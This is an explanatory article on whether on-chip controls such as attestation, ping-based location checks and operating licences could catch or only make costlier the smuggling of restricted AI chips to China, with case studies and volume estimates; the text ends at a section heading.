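# Would On-Chip Controls Catch AI Chip Smuggling or Only Make It More Expensive?

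## What are on-chip controls, and what is the dispute about them?

On-chip controls are functions in a computer chip, its firmware or its enclosure that report where or how the chip is used, or limit its use. The technical literature calls them on-chip mechanisms or hardware-enabled mechanisms. Researchers and members of the US Congress have proposed using them to enforce American export rules on AI chips, the high-end processors (mostly data-centre graphics processors, or GPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models.

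The AI chip trade is small and concentrated. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites figures that put high-end data-centre AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. A leading AI developer may use more than 100,000 at once. Analysts usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100 and add up those of different strength as H100-equivalents.

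### What the United States restricts

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A year later it added some consumer GPUs to the rules and required licences for exports to dozens more countries that it suspected of passing chips on, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

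The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules, decides on licences and investigates violations. In late 2026, its dividing line for China is just above Nvidia's H200. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips to China case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets that line at a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000.

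BIS presumes that it will deny license applications for chips above either limit, which in practice bars Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation past the H200, and the Vera Rubin chips that Nvidia now sells. For chips below both limits, the exporter must certify, among other things, that the exports will not delay American buyers' orders, that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers, and that the recipient screens its own users. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before the chips are exported.

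BIS has used this route to approve sales of nearly 880,000 chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Approval doesn't guarantee delivery, because Beijing also restricts H200 imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed chips to China in November 2026 without explaining why.

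The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if a dealer in a third country wants to send an H200 on to China, or if a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary wants to buy one.

On 19 November 2026, BIS closed part of the gap around third countries by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent company (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires a licence for chips going anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will be used in a data centre that rents "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is about 760 H100-equivalents.

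### Why anyone would put the control in the chip

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user its export was not approved for. It often involves transshipment, which here means sending goods through a third country to hide their final destination. Nobody seriously disputes that diversion happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

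BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to overseas buyers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the difficulty to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview. American companies design most of these chips, but factories abroad make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, the BIS roster of blacklisted organisations. But CNAS points out that a smuggler can set up a new shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose one and list it.

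The idea of enforcing export controls through the hardware took shape around the second round of controls, when BIS asked the public in October 2023 for "hardware-based technical solutions" that would limit the training of large AI models. BIS suggested that it could exempt chips with such features from the restrictions. Two reports in 2024 gave the idea its present form. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence. CNAS put enforcing export controls first among the uses and checking compliance with future international AI agreements later. The other report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed licensing chips by the amount of work they do.

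Both reports build on existing technology. Apple's iPhones already use a hardware mechanism to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses one to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS says the difficulty is that commercial versions don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the device. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden these mechanisms.

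### How a chip proves which chip it is

Most of these proposals rely on attestation, a signed statement by which a chip proves its identity, and often the state of its software, to someone far away. The chip signs with a device key, a secret number that is unique to that chip and never leaves it. The chip combines this key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone who has a matching second number, which can be public, can check the signature, but forging one requires the secret key.

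Suppose a server is checking whether chip 4711 is still running. It sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. The server then checks the signature against the public number on file for that chip. The random number has to be new each time, because otherwise a recording of an earlier answer would pass. The chip can also include a fingerprint of its firmware in what it signs, so that the server can check its software.

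A valid signature shows only that something holding the device key of chip 4711 answered just now. It is evidence about the chip only as long as the key exists nowhere else. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who manages to read the key can load it onto another chip in a permitted country and have that chip answer instead.

### Three families of mechanism

One family of on-chip controls reports a chip's location. In the leading version, ping-based location verification, a landmark server (a trusted server at a known place) sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. For example, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because congestion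 or an indirect route can also cause delay. With landmark servers in suitable places, this method can show that a chip is not in China without showing which building it is in. A location check by itself does not affect the chip's performance.

Operating licences work like a prepaid card. The chip runs at full power only while it has a valid licence, which the provider signs with a cryptographic key. In the version that Kulp and colleagues proposed, a meter inside the chip measures its work, for example by counting clock cycles or data moved to memory. When the chip has used up its allowance, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence. Each licence contains the ID number of one chip, so a smuggler can't buy one licence and use it on a thousand chips. Intel already sells something similar to customers, who pay to unlock certain functions in processors they own.

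Physical protection makes the chip or its enclosure hard to open unnoticed. A tamper-evident device shows lasting traces when someone has opened it, while a tamper-responding device erases its keys or disables itself. CNAS saw tamper-evidence as the more feasible next step and thought it might suffice where inspectors can visit occasionally. Stronger protection would make those visits less necessary. Against smuggling, physical protection matters mostly because the other two kinds of control depend on it. Without it, an owner could undermine location reports by copying the device key, or an operating licence by disconnecting the meter.

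### Preventing, detecting, deterring, raising the cost

People who argue about whether on-chip controls "work" often mean different things by the word. A control can prevent use, so that a diverted chip doesn't run or runs badly. It can detect diversion, so that someone in authority learns of it. It can deter would-be smugglers, who stay out of the trade because they expect punishment. Or it can make each diverted chip take more money, time or skill than before. CNAS describes location checks as a way to detect and deter diversion, and operating licences as a way to prevent unauthorised use.

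An invented shipment shows how different catching smuggling can be from making it more expensive. A broker registers a company in a third country, claims to run a data centre there and buys 512 restricted chips for $20 million. A customer in Shenzhen will pay $30 million for them. Freight, false papers and bribes cost $2 million, leaving a profit of $8 million. The broker keeps the chips in a rented hall for a month, then ships them to Shenzhen.

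Suppose the chips' only control is that they answer location checks. In the sixth week, their replies either take too long to have come from the address on file or stop. Detection has worked, because BIS now has a lead, but the chips are still training models in Shenzhen at full speed. The prospect of detection might well have deterred the broker if it were a reseller with a warehouse and a reputation, but a shell company with a hired director would have closed before an investigator arrived.

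Now suppose the customer wants no alarm at all, and the broker pays an engineer $1 million to copy all the device keys onto a machine in the rented hall. The replies keep arriving on time, so the check fails to detect the smuggling. Evading it costs the broker an eighth of the profit, but the shipment still goes ahead because $7 million is left. If the order had been for 32 chips, the profit before the engineer's fee would have been half a million dollars, too little to cover the fee, and the deal would not have gone ahead.

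If the same 512 chips had operating licences with an allowance lasting about 90 days, the result would be the opposite. Unless someone defeated the mechanism, the chips would stop working in the fourth month, leaving the customer with expensive chips it could not use. BIS might never learn where they went, because it could not tell a chip in Shenzhen that had stopped renewing its licence from one that had burned out in the rented hall. A tamper-evident seal would not help in any of these scenarios, because no inspector would see the chips again.

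### The dispute

Supporters of on-chip controls argue that even if the controls miss some smuggling, they would be a large improvement on what exists now. According to CNAS, once a chip has left the country, neither its exporter nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to know who holds it. Supporters say the controls would also show which resellers and countries smuggled chips pass through, so BIS could target its restrictions better. O'Gara and colleagues add that honest buyers would benefit, because if the US government knew where chips end up, it would have less reason to extend controls to whole third countries over a few smugglers.

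Critics reply that determined buyers will get around the mechanism and that it will burden honest ones. A smuggler's customer has the chip and can spend as long as necessary trying to defeat its protections, and supporters concede that today's commercial protections weren't designed to withstand that. Law-abiding operators would have to connect isolated data centres to outside servers, risk false alarms and trust that the mechanism has no hidden purpose. There is a precedent for that last worry in the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency encryption device with a built-in back door for government officials. CNAS cites it as the example to avoid.

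The chip industry has mostly raised a different objection, that tracking may not be feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking mandates in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection has become harder to defend. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But on 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tool for verifying the identity and location of their chips, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and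 tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports. This is good evidence that a chip company can build tracking. But the critics' better argument was always that customers might defeat the tracking, and this is hardly any evidence against that.

In CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen take a middle position. They expect location verification to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, at a price that is "feasible but non-trivial". They also warn of significant shortcomings that they think have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable".

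That may be a little too pessimistic. Nobody can count the brokers who give up, but researchers can estimate how much it costs to attack a chip and how much a smuggled chip earns. They can also find out whether one successful attack works on every chip of that model (a shared break) or whether the attacker has to start again on each one. In the invented shipment, $1 million bought the keys to all 512 chips, or about $2,000 a chip. If the engineer had needed $20,000 for each chip, the total would have exceeded $10 million and the broker would have lost money.

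## How do restricted chips reach China, and how many?

After leaving TSMC's factories in Taiwan, an AI chip may go abroad for testing, sometimes more than once. A server maker such as Dell or Super Micro Computer then builds it into a server, usually with seven others, and sells the server to a cloud company or through distributors and resellers. In the main public cases, smugglers bought the chips openly rather than stealing them, hid who would use them and where, and moved them after the sale.

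### Shell companies and false labels

One fairly small case is the best established because it ended in guilty pleas. Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, founded a company called Hao Global in 2014, left it idle for ten years, and began using it in October 2024 to order H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. The company had almost no assets and worked from a vacant office suite. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and individuals tied to China paid for the chips. Because others supplied the money, the shell company risked little.

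Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence. The first batch then went to Singapore in November 2024, with papers describing it as "Computer Servers", and from there to Hong Kong. Federal agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, but the scheme ran until May. In total, Hao Global bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, cites a figure of 1,776 H100s from the plea agreement. The US attorney called Hsu's November 2025 conviction the first in an AI chip diversion case.

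Other smugglers change the label on the product itself. Prosecutors have charged Fanyue Gong, a New York resident, with hiring workers in a New Jersey warehouse to replace Nvidia's labels on chips with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched them do it, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Chinese sellers have told journalists that they used cruder disguises, relabelling shipments as tea or toys.

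### Southeast Asia and the universities

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, used trade data to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports, citing the C4ADS investigation, that some of the chips had travelled from Taiwan to Vietnam, where there are testing plants, so the shipments can look legitimate. Two companies dominated the imports in Hong Kong. One of them, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, shortly before Washington tightened its rules. Records for some valuable shipments showed no weight, freight or insurance cost, and the declared values were suspiciously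 round.

Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips. But since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American ones out of the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport stopped 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October. Each shipment was worth $12 million to $13 million and was declared as ordinary electronics or computer parts. The officers suspect that one network is behind the shipments and link it to at least five seizures, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports. They haven't disclosed what type of chip they found or where it was going.

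Other embargoed buyers may use the same route. In October 2026 Foshan Runli Technology, a Chinese reseller, advertised 80 servers with 640 B300s, a top chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It said the servers were in Malaysia and could go to Russia through Hong Kong, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026). WireScreen, the research firm that found the advertisement, could not confirm that Runli had ever shipped a restricted chip.

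C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. They bought the chips as part of multimillion-dollar contracts, through small companies without credentials. These purchases look more like the last step of the other routes, although C4ADS treats them as a separate route. A contract between a university and a local supplier doesn't show how the supplier got the chips. The supplier also faces little risk at home, because selling export-controlled chips is legal in China.

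The amounts C4ADS traced through trade data and university contracts add up to $15.1 million, less than a third of what Hao Global alone got through. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, so it almost certainly understated the volume. The records are good evidence of how chips move, but they are a poor basis for estimating the number of chips.

### The big buyers

In March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people connected with a server maker widely believed to be Super Micro. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers with Nvidia chips for customers in China. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, the servers went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then on to China, and the conspirators had them repacked in unmarked boxes. Dummy servers stood in for the missing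 ones when a Commerce Department inspector came. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* places the buying company in Thailand and names the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a recipient, which Alibaba denies.

News reports often give the size of this scheme as $2.5 billion, which is the value of all the servers the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors explicitly trace only about $510 million worth of servers to China, over a few weeks in April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the company's servers ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth did.

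One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 to obstructing justice and to three conspiracy charges covering export violations, smuggling and fraud. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. A court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

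C4ADS cites Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, as an example of opaque ownership. Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by 2025, and C4ADS found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. A company that runs data centres has better cover than one with an empty office, like Hao Global, because it has a plausible reason to buy tens of thousands of chips.

Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China because Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The remaining 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they could also be in storage or with a lawful buyer, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. Singapore has been investigating the company since 2025. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it had not cleared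 Megaspeed or its local subsidiary and was checking whether chips had left the country, although the prime minister said there was no sign that they had.

Bloomberg also found two Blackwell systems in a Shanghai data centre through the financial records of the Chinese companies that installed them. GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США*, which relays the report in Ukrainian, describes one as a rack of 72 GPUs that had served as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan (about $14 million). The data centre has links to a former Megaspeed employee, and a source told Bloomberg that some of the servers had first gone to Aperia, an official Nvidia cloud partner in Singapore. Nobody has established how the systems got from there to Shanghai, or whether Megaspeed was involved.

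In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over illegal exports of B300s to China. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that the alleged scheme used a Taiwanese server trader on the list of approved GPU buyers. Singapore had charged three people with fraud in February 2025, in a case involving $390 million worth of servers. Both cases rest on allegations. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises a report of another alleged method, which The Information attributed to suppliers of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Data centres in permitted countries allegedly installed the chips, let inspectors see them, then took the servers apart and shipped them to China. A location check would have shown the chips at their permitted sites until they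 were shipped.

Purchases this large are a problem for on-chip controls because smugglers can spread a fixed cost over more chips. In the invented shipment, the engineer's $1 million fee came to about $2,000 a chip. Epoch AI estimates that the Super Micro servers held around 80,000 chips, which would bring the same fee down to $12.50 a chip.

Public cases probably exaggerate how concentrated the trade is, though, because a billion-dollar buyer is easier to notice than a dealer with a few boxes. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, many of them handling dozens of chips a month. The *New York Times* found a similar number, and one vendor described companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time. Small sellers like these would find an expensive attack much harder to afford than large buyers would, unless they could buy it ready-made.

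### From cases to totals

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of the H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000. So nearly nine-tenths of the total depends on an indictment that has not gone to trial and on a discrepancy in one company's inventory.

CSET's Feldgoise told Tavenner that the known schemes together set a minimum for the volume of smuggling. Epoch AI says its sum is neither a minimum nor a maximum, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI's view seems better, at least while the two largest cases are unresolved. Epoch AI still thinks the true total is almost certainly higher than the documented one, since most smuggling probably goes unnoticed.

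Epoch AI estimates that true total using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how much the results vary. The first of Epoch AI's two models starts from the allegations, discounts them for errors, and scales them up to account for undiscovered cases.

A rough estimate counts three-quarters of the Super Micro servers, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases, which together come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth for faulty reporting leaves about 150,000. The total is then around 600,000 if journalists and investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, 300,000 if they have found half, and 1.5 million if they have found a tenth.

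The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, with a 90% range from 10% to 80%, drawing on detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because a smuggler who is caught also exposes earlier shipments. This reasoning is sensible, but it is still an analogy. The model's median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

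The second model estimates the market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. Its median estimate is 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two models into its published estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of all AI computing power in China at the central estimate, and the majority at the top of the range.

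CNAS's better-known figure, 140,000 chips, looks far lower but covers only 2024 and counts chips of any strength as one each. CNAS modelled shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy large lots and send part of them on. Its authors also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with stated stocks that implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. They call those data patchy and likely unreliable. A third estimate, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter *ChinaTalk*, extends CNAS's work to 2025. Epoch AI puts all three on the same scale:

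| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| *ChinaTalk* | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| *ChinaTalk* | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
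| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI and *ChinaTalk* give similar chip counts for 2024. Their 2025 estimates differ more in H100-equivalents, partly because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, each of which counts as considerably more than one H100, while *ChinaTalk* assumed more H100s.

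The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not fully independent. *ChinaTalk* started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about the number and size of sellers. Epoch AI's two models also share several cases. Averaging the two models narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent.

Customs data provide a more independent check. China's recorded imports from Malaysia should roughly match Malaysia's recorded exports to China, so a large gap suggests that someone lied at one border. In September 2026 Epoch AI found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion worth of advanced chips passing illegally through Malaysia to China between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. At the price per chip implied by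 the Super Micro servers, that would be nearly 100,000 chips through one country in 15 months. Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit or different customs categories, so these figures don't prove smuggling, but they do make the lowest estimates harder to believe.

### Nvidia's half of one percent

Nvidia maintains that smuggling is a "nonfactor". A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware in October 2026 that the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to "less than one half of one percent" and was tiny compared with China's existing domestic computing power.

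The first part may well be true. Nvidia didn't say what total the percentage is based on, but the spokesperson also mentioned "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries". If the total is 20 million, the roughly 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case are 0.4% of it. This count leaves out every chip that hasn't led to a court case, including any that Megaspeed diverted. The total may also include gaming cards, which would lower the share further.

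Even Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But export controls are meant to limit China's supply, and smuggling can be a large part of that supply even if it is a small part of Nvidia's business. The spokesperson's second comparison fails by that measure, because the alleged cases alone, if true, equal about a quarter of the computing power that China has imported legally or made itself.

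### Traces in finished models

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has found a way to tell from a published AI model what kind of chip created it. A model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Before training, software fills them with random-looking values calculated from a starting number, the seed. Training changes most of the weights but leaves some as they were, such as those reserved for symbols that never occur in the training text.

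A GPU divides the work of filling in these values among parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example, in which the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, but positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40. The pattern of surviving values therefore depends on the chip. Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, have 132 processing units. The Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

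DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, then tested the best matches on weights the search had not used. In November 2026 he reported Blackwell patterns in six models from four Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue ran the software on a real B300, which reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights exactly. An H100 reproduced none of them, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match. According to Fakti.bg, the method also gave the correct result for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

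The one rival explanation for the pattern is AMD's MI300X, which can produce the same layout if its owner switches off about half of its processing units. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five models. Use of the MI300X would make little difference to the export question anyway, because the United States restricts that hardware too, as The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) points out.

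A bigger limitation is that the pattern identifies only the chip that created the starting values. In principle, a single server could have created them before the training moved elsewhere. DePue estimates that the main training runs used around 12,000 Blackwells but has little confidence in the number. The weights also don't show where the chip was located, and Chinese companies may have rented Blackwells abroad legally.

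People with knowledge of the matter separately told The Information that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Blackwells in the data centres of two Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, has accused the company of obtaining Blackwell servers and of using others in Thailand. If both accounts are right, the same fingerprint could come from a smuggled chip or a rented one.

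### Chips on open monitoring pages

Lava, an Israeli security firm, scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers with pages listing over 12,000 GPUs that anyone could read without a password (Help Net Security, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, 2026). The pages came from DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that many data centres use to show their own staff each GPU's model, unique ID, temperature and workload.

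In October Lava reported that 32 of the GPUs at Chinese internet addresses were B300s, enough to fill four ordinary servers. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Lava found 374 Blackwell chips of four models at Chinese addresses, most of them in groups of eight, as in a data-centre server. The total number of GPUs in China is less clear, because Lava's October post gives 4,724 and the country breakdown that Help Net Security published gives 1,967.

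Lava warned that an internet address does not prove location, because an operator can route traffic through China from hardware elsewhere. It also said the finding did not establish a violation of export rules. The Information traced the addresses to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. Carriers assign addresses to their customers, so the servers could belong to any of China Telecom's customers, although some headlines put the chips inside the company's network.

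The unique IDs may be more useful than the addresses. If Nvidia or the server makers recorded which buyer received which chip, investigators could use the 32 IDs to trace the chips back to their first sale. Supporters of location reporting want something close to this, but here the information was exposed by accident, because some operators hadn't bothered to hide their chips. Those operators could have taken the pages offline with a firewall setting. And since the chips don't sign what the program publishes, anyone could have put up a page with a false model name and a made-up ID.

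## How can a chip show where it is?

A location check for export controls has to work even if the owner wants to lie, unlike the monitoring pages that Lava found. Ping-based location verification relies on the verifier's own measurement of how long the chip's reply takes to arrive. Researchers developed the technique mostly to check whether cloud companies were keeping customers' data in the agreed country. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, adapted it to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

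### One timed exchange

An unsigned design memo that builds on the IAPS study and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes the procedure. The computer that houses the chip makes the first contact, because data-centre firewalls usually block unexpected messages from outside. It opens an encrypted connection to one landmark server, which passes the chip's network address to other landmarks near the place where the chip is supposed to be. Each landmark then does the following:

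1. It generates a new random number, notes the time and sends the number.
2. The computer's ordinary processor (CPU) receives the number and hands it to the AI chip, because most GPUs can't run the exchange themselves.
3. The AI chip signs the number with its device key, and the CPU sends the signature back.
4. The landmark notes the time again and checks the signature.

The landmark typically repeats this 20 times and keeps the fastest result, which is closest to the true travel time because congestion can only slow a message down. Only the landmark needs a clock, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

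The random number prevents replays and also stops the chip from answering early, because nobody can sign a number before receiving it. The owner can still delay a reply. These protections assume that nobody has extracted the device key, a risk that Tee and Happel raise in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

The time that the landmark measures has three parts: the challenge travels to the chip, the chip signs it, and the reply travels back. The distance therefore can't be more than

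distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance. The strict limit is 150 km per millisecond of round trip, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond.

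The processing time in the formula has to be the shortest time signing could take, not the usual time. Suppose signing usually takes 4 milliseconds but a well-tuned machine can do it in 2. If the landmark subtracts 4, the owner of the tuned machine can keep the chip up to 200 km of fibre farther away than it appears. Subtracting only 2 prevents this, but makes an honest chip on an ordinary machine appear up to 200 km farther away than it is.

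The choice of signal speed involves a similar trade-off. IAPS uses the speed of light in fibre for its examples. An attacker might beat that speed with radio or laser links, although IAPS notes that switching between fibre and another medium takes time and could cancel the gain. Using the speed of light in a vacuum removes this risk but makes every circle on the map 50% wider. When IAPS applied the vacuum speed to real ping times, it found that chips fairly close to a landmark would often fail the check, perhaps more than half the time.

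Real connections are slower than either limit, sometimes much slower. IAPS gives average round trips of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is around nine times as far. Internet providers route traffic according to their commercial agreements and spare capacity, so it often takes a long detour.

Deliberately delaying replies doesn't help a smuggler much if the chip must prove it is in a permitted place. A later reply widens the circle in which the chip could be, and the chip fails the check once that circle reaches China. Delay is much more useful against systems that estimate a chip's exact position from its reply times. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of going undetected.

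With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. The design memo proposes shrinking the circles by calibration. The landmarks, whose positions are known, ping one another to measure how far signals travel in a given time on that part of the internet. The verifier then fits a curve that lies above about 95% of the measured distances. For example, if replies that take 4 milliseconds nearly always come from within 250 km, the verifier can draw a circle with a radius of 250 km instead of 400 km.

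Calibration makes the circle smaller, but the smaller circle is no longer a physical limit. About one in 20 measurements will be faster than the calibration curve allows even when nobody is cheating, and an owner with an unusually fast line can beat the curve on purpose. Owners can lease "dark fibre", which is spare cable for private use that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates that one strand costs between $100 and $1,500 per mile per month. Dark fibre can't carry a signal faster than light travels in fibre, so an owner can use it to defeat the calibrated circle but not the original one.

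### An easy border and a hard one

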